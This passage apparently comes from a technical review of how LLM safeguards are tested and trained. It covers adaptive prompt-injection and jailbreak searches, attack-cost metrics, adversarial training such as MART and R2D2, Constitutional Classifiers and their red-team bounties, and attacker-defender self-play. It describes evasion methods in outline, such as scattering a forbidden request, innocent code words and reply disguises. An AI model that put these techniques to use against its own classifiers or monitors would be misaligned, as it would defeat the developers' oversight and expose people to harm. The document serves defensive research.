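The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with a search that used up to 800 queries, so some of the increase comes from repeated attempts. To see what a defence adds, researchers have to run the same search with and without it. Nasr and colleagues did this for the AgentDojo tests and also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

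| System | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

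MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The retraining cut the success rate of static attacks by 30 points but that of the search by only 4. It also raised the median number of queries to the search's first success from 14 to 37, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini. PIGuard helped more, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks.

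The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, so the static test missed both the model's weakness and the apparent benefit of Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they note that results vary considerably between runs of the search.

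### Repeated attempts and feedback

Unlike a static test, an adaptive attacker can try again and learn from each reply. Bayoumi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two advantages. Their attacker was a small model, Mistral 7B, which wrote up to ten jailbreaks for each of 300 HarmBench goals and saw the target's reply to each one. They tested three defences. The first was a self-reminder, which adds a note about safety after the user's message, and the second was Spotlighting. The third combined the two and also had the target reread its own reply in a fresh context and withhold it if harmful.

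| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 74% | 22% | 48% |
| Self-reminder | 23% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| Spotlighting | 20% | 57% | 7% | 31% |
| Combined, with reply check | 10% | 45% | 4% | 12% |

The attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the static prompts, within 7 points in every case, so the rise came from later attempts. To test whether feedback mattered, Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack on 100 goals against Qwen, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. With no defence, it achieved 70 goals, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the combined defence, it achieved 41 instead of 48. Neither difference was statistically significant, so most of the attacker's gain came from trying again.

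That may not hold for stronger attackers. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, its early attempts all scored badly. Partway through training, it found a few that had some success, then quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Repeated attempts without any learning would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The static test was also a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting looked equally good in that test, but with ten attempts the attacker succeeded about twice as often against Spotlighting. The static test did correctly show that the defences helped. On Qwen, the combined defence lowered the success rate by 24 points in the static test and by 29 points in the adaptive one. Most of its advantage came from the reply check, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests worded to sound harmful from 10% to 20%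 on Qwen and from 8% to 26% on Llama.

Adaptive tests also vary in strength. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of the 12 defences, reported a 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests, including MetaSecAlign. The models and attackers differed, so neither figure is the true rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave three leading models up to 15 rounds to attack other leading models in 21 scenarios. Success rates rose from 0% to 1% in the first round to 8% to 19% by the last. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, so a developer who uses a single adaptive attacker may miss more than half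 of the attacks that a few would find.

### What a failed attack can establish

Nasr and colleagues argue that a single working attack shows a defence is not robust, while an evaluation in which every attack fails can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Developers should therefore try as hard as they can to break their own defences, and a failed attempt is worth reporting only if it was serious.

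They draw on a decade of research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers repeatedly published defences at leading conferences that others then broke with variations on simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images failed once attackers adapted. Adding a detector for altered images also failed, because attackers could fool both at once. Generating new alterations against the classifier throughout its training did give meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of alteration used.

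Nasr and colleagues see the same mistakes in work on language models, where defences are harder to test. For images, programs can reliably find strong attacks with little computation, so anyone can check a new defence. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, so a defence may survive them only because the attacks were weak.

A defence's design may therefore be the best reason to trust it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check replies before sending them. Those attacks built on one another, so they weren't independent trials, and a cleverer attacker might still have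 succeeded.

How the code works is stronger evidence than the count. If a program blocks every reply that contains the murderer's name, no message can make the publisher's chatbot print that name. The guarantee is narrow, because the chatbot could still identify the murderer by his profession. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences in which the agent settles on a plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios an injection could not change what the agent does. Such agents can handle only a limited range of tasks.

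### Worst-case robustness and the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker can break a defence at all, and deliberately ignore how much effort it takes. They assume the attacker has a great deal of computing power. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it by running for 24 hours.

An attacker on a commercial service also has to avoid being banned. The automated attacks in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) defeated classifiers at Anthropic for only $330 and at OpenAI for only $210, but they took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, set off many warnings, and ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer would probably have lost the account long before succeeding. Against such a customer, a classifier combined with account monitoring is much stronger than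 the classifier alone.

Limiting an attacker's attempts works best when the model is already fairly robust. In tests of four models, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that a cap protected the stronger models considerably but had little effect on the weaker ones, which failed early anyway.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards with leading developers, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has examined, so all of them fail by the worst-case standard. They still differ in how long they take to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the later one's, partly because a publicly known jailbreak worked on the earlier system while the later one required a new jailbreak.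 AISI argues that such delays are valuable even if no safeguard lasts, because they give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

If the aim is to raise the cost of attacks, a test should measure cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent per goal, $\bar b$, by the attack success rate:

$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}}.$$

Suppose an attacker makes an average of 4 queries per goal on an undefended model and achieves 80% of the goals. The attacker then needs an average of 5 queries per success. If a defence raises the average to 9 queries per goal and lowers the success rate to 30%, the attacker needs 30 queries per success, six times as many.

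This figure assumes that attackers pay for each success separately, but they can reuse what they find. Someone who spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak can apply it to any number of requests and pass it on to others, who need almost no time or money to use it. A company that hosts its own model can block the jailbreak once it notices, but the developer of a model that anyone can download cannot. Bans and query limits are also less effective against prompt injection. A dishonest applicant can test versions of a CV on a copy of the recruiter's software and submit only the one that works, so the recruiter never sees the failed attempts.

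The appropriate standard depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do and whether the defender can respond to failed attempts. The publisher can reasonably settle for making attacks take more effort, since few people would work for seven hours to learn how a detective novel ends. A bank whose agent can transfer money has more reason to consider the worst case.

Most of the 12 defences look poor by either standard. An automated attacker can make 37 queries almost as easily as 14, so MetaSecAlign's extra protection would barely slow a real adversary. There is better evidence that MELON makes attacks harder. In the contest, it lowered the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

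### People, trained attackers and agents

How well an adaptive test measures robustness depends on the attacker's skill, and in 2025 people still had an advantage over automated search. Nasr and colleagues' contestants did better than the search as a group, but individual contestants were much closer to it. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios used in the comparison. The best of them succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

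Trained attackers have since outperformed people in at least one set of prompt-injection scenarios, where OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human red-teamers in 13%. AI agents can also design adaptive tests. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. A shortage of skilled human attackers is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for relying on a static test alone.

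## Training safeguards on a stored collection of attacks

A developer can train a safeguard on the attacks that beat it. In adversarial training, the developer pairs each attack with the response the model should have given and adjusts the model until it gives that response. This training covers only the attacks the developer has collected, but a real attacker can use others.

### The min-max objective

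A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ideally, a developer would choose the weights that hold up best when every attacker uses the most effective attack available:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(g,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A(g)} L(\theta,a,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $g$ for an attacker's goal, such as learning the murderer's name from the publisher's chatbot. The response the developer wants is $y$, and $D$ is the distribution of goals. $A(g)$ is the set of attacks the threat model allows for goal $g$, for instance all messages of up to 1,000 words. The loss $L$ is lower the more likely the model is to answer attack $a$ with $y$. Maximizing over $a$ gives the attack with the highest loss for each goal. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the goals, and minimizing over $\theta$ gives the weights with the lowest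 average.

Suppose only three attacks on the chatbot exist. One version of the chatbot reveals the murderer 1% of the time under each of the first two attacks and 60% of the time under the third. Another version reveals the murderer 25% of the time under each of the three. The first version reveals the murderer less often on average (21% against 25%). The second is better under the min-max objective, because an attacker who knew about the third attack would always use it against the first version.

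Nobody can calculate the inner maximum for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of just 20 tokens. Even an approximate search is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to generate a single attack with GCG against a model with 7 billion parameters, and training calls for thousands of attacks. Developers therefore replace $A(g)$ with a collection $S$ of attacks they have already found, and usually minimise the average loss over it:

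$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,y)\in S} L(\theta,a,y)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

$|S|$ is the number of stored attacks, $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much those tasks count. Without the second term, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

Substituting $S$ for the set of all attacks has two drawbacks. The worst attack in $S$ can't be worse than the worst attack overall, so a low training loss doesn't limit the damage from attacks outside the collection. The stored attacks also become outdated during training, because they beat an earlier version of the model. Refreshing them as training proceeds helps with this, but the collection can still include only attacks that the search finds.

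### Collecting, correcting and retraining

An early method for refreshing the collection came from Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*. They started with LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, taught it to follow instructions, and used it as both attacker and target. They also wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand. They kept some 750 for testing and used the rest to teach the attacker to write new prompts in the style of a given one. Each round then had five steps:

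1. The attacker takes prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two scoring models rate each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker, and answers that score well on both scales become training data for the target.
5. Both models train on their new data, and the next round begins.

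The method uses the helpfulness score instead of adding more ordinary tasks to the target's training data. One prompt asked what questions people who wanted to skip their taxes should ask an accountant. The target explained that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save. This answer qualified because it scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. A flat refusal of another prompt also scored 0.91 for safety, but it did not qualify because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness.

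The target learns from its own good answers, so the method must get good answers to prompts that the target usually fails on. In the first round, Ge and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt, then trained the target to give the resulting answers without the instruction. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed.

The table shows how often the target gave an unsafe answer, according to the safety scoring model.

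| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A separate test set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between the first and second rounds, the failure rate on the researchers' fixed test prompts fell by a third, while the attacker's success rate rose slightly. After four rounds, new attacks still worked about twice as often as the test prompts. A developer who looked only at the results for the test prompts (the first row) would have overestimated the progress.

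The safety scoring model also exaggerated the improvement. It had selected the training data, so the target had learned to produce answers that this particular model rated highly. Human raters found that unsafe answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of 54%, while the scoring model measured a drop of 85%. The scoring model had flagged more answers than people did before training, and it flagged fewer afterwards. By the human ratings, the trained target still gave unsafe answers more often than Llama 2-Chat 70B (4.2%), which Meta had trained with large amounts of human red-teaming.

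The target's helpfulness scores fell by 3–4% on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacker's successes no longer supplied enough training data, although the target still gave unsafe answers to one in ten of the attacker's prompts. They suggested bringing in other attack methods or people at that point.

### Refreshing attacks throughout training

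Mazeika and colleagues published the R2D2 training method alongside their HarmBench test. R2D2 updates its attacks much more often than *MART* does. It keeps a pool of 180 GCG attacks and, at each training step, draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of gradient search against the current model, and then trains the model to resist them. Every 50 training steps, it replaces 20% of the pool with new starting points to keep the attacks varied.

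Two losses teach the model to resist. GCG tries to make the model begin its reply with a particular compliant phrase $t$. If $r$ is a fixed refusal, the losses for attack $a$ are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-P(t\mid a)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log P(r\mid a).$$

The first loss trains the model to give the compliant phrase a lower probability. This loss is 2.3 when the phrase has a probability of 90%, and only 0.01 when the probability is 1%. The second loss makes the refusal more likely. A third, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

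The whole R2D2 run took 128 GPU-hours, whereas running GCG from scratch for every attack in the 500 training steps would have taken more than 1,300. The attacks were weaker, however, because each one in the pool received about 110 search steps on average over the whole run, compared with about 500 in a full GCG search, and the search started over whenever an attack was replaced.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, a small open model. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a version of the same model that its developers had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The table also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained on several rounds of attacks written by people.

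| Attack | Zephyr | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack used in R2D2 training | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Few-shot prompting, which imitates earlier attacks | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR, which revises a readable prompt | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, a tree search over readable prompts | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
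| The harmful request with no attack | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 64 percentage points, but PAIR's by only 11 and TAP's by only 6. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with resisting attacks. Before R2D2 training, Zephyr complied with two-thirds of undisguised harmful requests, so any refusal training would have helped. After the training, PAIR still succeeded more than three times as often as asking directly.

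Llama 2 resisted PAIR and TAP much better than the R2D2 model did, but was about six times as vulnerable to GCG. Each model did well against attacks that resembled its training data, but the two differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks used in training.

The R2D2 model also had trouble with harmful requests that came with a supporting passage of text. It complied with 48% of these when there was no attack, compared with only 1% of short, self-contained requests. Its general abilities were slightly lower too. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard instruction-following version of Mistral 7B.

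### Recognising attacks instead of harmful requests

Several rules can fit the same collection of attacks. Suppose that in all 200 of the publisher's stored attacks, the attacker claims to have finished the book. A chatbot could resist every attack by never naming the murderer, or by refusing anyone who says they have finished the book. Both rules produce the same loss on the stored attacks. The second may be easier to learn because it depends on a single phrase, but it turns away honest readers and fails against an attacker who poses as a librarian instead.

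Ordinary examples can eliminate the second rule only if they closely resemble the attacks. A thousand questions about publication dates wouldn't help, but conversations with genuine readers who have finished the book and want to discuss its setting would show that the phrase itself isn't harmful.

Ge and colleagues saw a similar result when they used GCG instead of their own attacker. Its odd-looking strings drew the most harmful replies in the first round, but lost much of their effect once the target had trained on them. The training improved the target only modestly on test prompts written in ordinary language. The researchers think the target could easily recognise the strings because they were ungrammatical and always came at the end of the request.

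Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran into the same limit in preliminary experiments before *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). When they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the improvement didn't reliably carry over to different settings, such as from text to code. A collection can also leave out whole languages or forms of conversation. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues automated longer conversations in several languages. Conversations in languages other than English exposed up to 195% more safety failures than the usual single messages in English, or nearly three times as many. Some of that increase may come from the extra turns rather than the language.

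Researchers have since mostly extended these methods rather than abandoned them. *MTSA* (2025) applies repeated rounds of attack and training to longer conversations and uses *MART* as a baseline. Some of its attack goals come from HarmBench and AdvBench, so neither collection would be a fair test of a model trained on attacks with those goals. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents R2D2 and HarmBench as a way to develop attacks and defences together.

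Sharma and colleagues report that leading models, including Claude and Llama 3, are commonly fine-tuned on red-team attacks but remained vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. Later training-based defences, such as Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal activity, also failed against adaptive attackers. Some developers now train the attacker and the model together, while Anthropic put much of its effort into separate classifiers.

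### Training classifiers from written rules

A classifier that reads the model's reply doesn't need to recognise the attack. Instructions for making a nerve agent look much the same whichever jailbreak produced them, unless the attack also disguises the reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore built their training data around forbidden content and used attacks mainly to vary its form.

They call their lists of permitted and forbidden content a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories included obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted categories included common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The rest of the process had four steps:

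1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Programs and language models vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, alone or in combination.
3. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks for the forbidden requests, including long ones and ones that span several messages.
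4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and replies from contractors, then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. A single high estimate is therefore enough to block the reply, however harmless the rest looks. To prepare the classifier for this, the researchers gradually changed what they trained. If $s_k$ is the estimate at token $k$, the value they trained at token $t$ was

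$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega\max_{k\le t}s_k,$$

where $\omega$ rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, every estimate received its own correction, which kept training stable. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counted, as in actual use.

Training on harmless examples made the classifiers better at catching attacks. Leaving out the harmless examples generated from the permitted categories reduced robustness considerably, even though the contractors' harmless data remained. The researchers set each threshold to keep false alarms below a limit, so if a classifier can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry, they have to raise its threshold to avoid flagging students' questions, and more attacks get through. More training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers all generally improved detection.

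Training on generated attacks improved an early prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of the later version that cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. The attack generator's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the distinction the classifier had to learn. The later version's result therefore came from written rules and automated variations, not from a program that searched for the classifiers' weaknesses. The researchers recommend training on a generated attack only after checking that it gets a harmful reply from a model without safeguards.

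### What automated and human tests found

The automated test ran the same 10,000 attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers, so the drop in jailbreak success directly measures the classifiers' effect. Of these attacks, 5,681 used techniques or transformations absent from the training data. Testing on them gives better evidence than testing on familiar attacks, but the same team assembled both the training and test attacks. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds using its own jailbreak dataset, which may have made the result slightly too favourable.

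The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons. The unfamiliar attacks disguised the request in new ways, but the harmful replies were not necessarily new. Some attacks also made Claude's replies less coherent, and therefore more suspicious.

The 4.4% doesn't include replies that the classifier stopped too late. In a check of 10,000 replies, about 1.2% revealed harmful information before the output classifier cut them off.

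The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by an average of 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That average understates the effect on chemists. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations in a public collection of user queries, on top of those Claude itself refused, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

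The test with human attackers came earlier and used the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

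In a week-long public trial in February 2025, however, four participants got Claude, guarded by the new technique, to answer all eight of Anthropic's questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had held for the first five days. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the trial. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

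The two kinds of test measure different things. The 4.4% success rate means that the classifiers blocked most of the attacks on one list, and it can be compared precisely with the rate for the unguarded model. It does not show how long a determined group would need to find a universal jailbreak. That took about six days in the public trial, but the figure applies only to those participants under those conditions.

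People also found problems outside the classifiers. An error in the deployment code let bounty participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. A fixed list of attacks run directly on a classifier would have missed this error. Other participants exploited the grading system, either by rewording questions until they sounded innocent or by getting very long replies that scored points through their length.

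### The second generation

Besides using innocent code words, attackers got past the first classifiers by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text and having the model put it back together. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between the two reduced scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers even less.

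The exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request, took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. A detector that uses less compute screens each exchange first. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage, because a flagged exchange goes to the stronger exchange classifier and is not refused outright.

In the final system, the detector that needs less compute is a linear probe, which reuses activations the model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

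Cunningham and colleagues had to change the loss to train the probe. Two conversations can begin identically even though only one later becomes harmful, and an ordinary loss would train the probe to give their shared, harmless opening a 50% chance of harm. The new loss gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the harmful part began.

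Human red-teamers tested four systems. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
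| Two-stage classifier | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the researchers' own exchange classifier, which used the most of the four. It uses about 29 times less than the first generation, partly because of newer models and better engineering. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

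Most of the drop in the refusal rate doesn't come from the new design. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier did.

The human tests also give only rough evidence about which system is most robust. Thirteen high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries is about twice the exchange classifier's rate of two in 226,000. But if both systems were equally vulnerable and every query were an independent trial, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final system, which had one jailbreak. The questions and rewards also changed partway through the series, and the systems guarded different versions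 of Claude.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Outside experts broke the two-stage version, so its successor could be broken too.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to a limited set of cases, and also recommend regular human red-teaming. They propose using automated red-teaming to generate better training data. A program that searches for failures in the current classifiers could supply attacks that the written rules and stock variations don't produce.

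## Training attacker and defender against each other

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as the safeguard trained on it improves. Self-play keeps the attacks current by training an attacker and a defender together and rewarding each for beating the other. Once the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. An earlier method, *MART*, came close to this by alternating between attacker and target over four rounds, and *SEAS* (2024) used a similar scheme with three. Newer systems alternate much more often, in some cases updating both sides after every batch of attacks.

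### What each side sees, does and earns

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Each turn starts with a plain request, which is either harmful, such as writing a program that deletes government files, or a harmless look-alike, such as writing a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the request, either to disguise a harmful one or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten message and answers it. Both roles can reason before they write, but neither sees the other's reasoning.

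A judging model then decides whether the message was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. Let $h$ be the reward for avoiding a harmful reply and $r$ the reward for choosing correctly between refusing and helping. The defender earns:

| Message | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+r$ |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | $h-r$ |
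| Harmful | Harmful help | $-h-r$ |
| Harmless | Safe help | $h+r$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-r$ |

The attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The attacker can win by getting a harmful reply or by provoking a needless refusal. Because some of the messages are harmless, the defender can't win by refusing everything. A smaller additional reward encourages the attacker to keep the original intent of the request.

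A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender answers every message safely. In that version, an unsafe reply is worth −1 to the defender, a refusal is worth 0, and any other safe reply is worth between 0 and 1. Suppose the defender answered some message unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker that always sent this message would leave the defender with −1, so the equilibrium attacker must leave it with no more than that. But the defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

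This result covers only messages that the rules allow the attacker to send, and "safe" means only that the judge accepts the reply. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same message, but language models sample their replies. With sampling, the argument guarantees only that the defender's average reward is at least 0 for messages that the equilibrium attacker never sends. A defender could meet this condition while giving one unsafe reply in ten, since rewards of 1 for the nine safe replies and −1 for the unsafe one average 0.8.

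Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the publisher's chatbot can learn to resist people who pose as readers or people who pose as librarians, but learning to resist one makes it forget how to resist the other. The attacker poses as a reader until the chatbot resists, then as a librarian until it resists that, then as a reader again. Each side keeps beating the other's latest version, but more rounds of training don't make the chatbot any safer.

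### Results with one shared model

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Self-play needed no more GPU memory than training against a fixed set of attacks, but took 44–48% longer because the model also had to write attacks. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. The first three columns of results give attack success rates on existing collections of jailbreaks. The fourth gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and the last shows how often a judge preferred its replies to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

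| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74% | 13% | 22% | 99% | 37% |
| Fixed attacks | 51% | 8% | 12% | 98% | 23% |
| Self-play | 27% | 5% | 4% | 96% | 21% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 51% | 8% | 10% | 99% | 36% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37% | 6% | 11% | 97% | 38% |

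Without ordinary conversations in the training data, self-play produced the most robust model, but both methods made general replies much worse. Adding conversations restored the quality of these replies but reduced robustness somewhat. Self-play then kept a clear advantage only on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests used in training.

Adaptive attacks still succeeded often after training. PAIR's success rate fell from 22% on the original 14B model to 11% on the version trained with self-play and conversations. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. Liu and colleagues compared their models only with the originals in these tests, so the results don't show whether self-play protects better than training against fixed attacks.

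They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas the self-play attacker used no single tactic for more than 30% of its attacks. In Tava's experiments, however, training the defender as well only delayed the attacker's collapse.

### Separate models and different rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt can't be a safe defender, and that a shared model might also learn to refuse to attack. They therefore trained the attacker and defender as separate models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker had to be a version with its refusals removed, because the standard version would not write attacks.

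Paulus and colleagues argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the defender has neither refused well nor helped, so it loses and the attacker wins. They instead reward the attacker when the defender misjudges the request, either by complying with a harmful one or by deflecting a harmless one. The attacker therefore gets no reward for causing gibberish.

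They also changed how the models learn. Their judge picks the better of two replies, because language models tend to compare replies more reliably than they score them. The training text is generated with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which keeps one unusual update from having too much influence.

The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B for the full method and for versions that each lack one part. In the version with a fixed attacker, the attacker learned the required output format but was not trained to beat the defender.

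| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-play by Liu and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| With a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| With a judge that scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| With text from the latest weights only | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker is what makes the method self-play. It helped, especially on WildJailbreak, but most of the improvement occurred without it. The kind of judge and the source of the training text mattered more, and a developer with a fixed attacker could also choose those.

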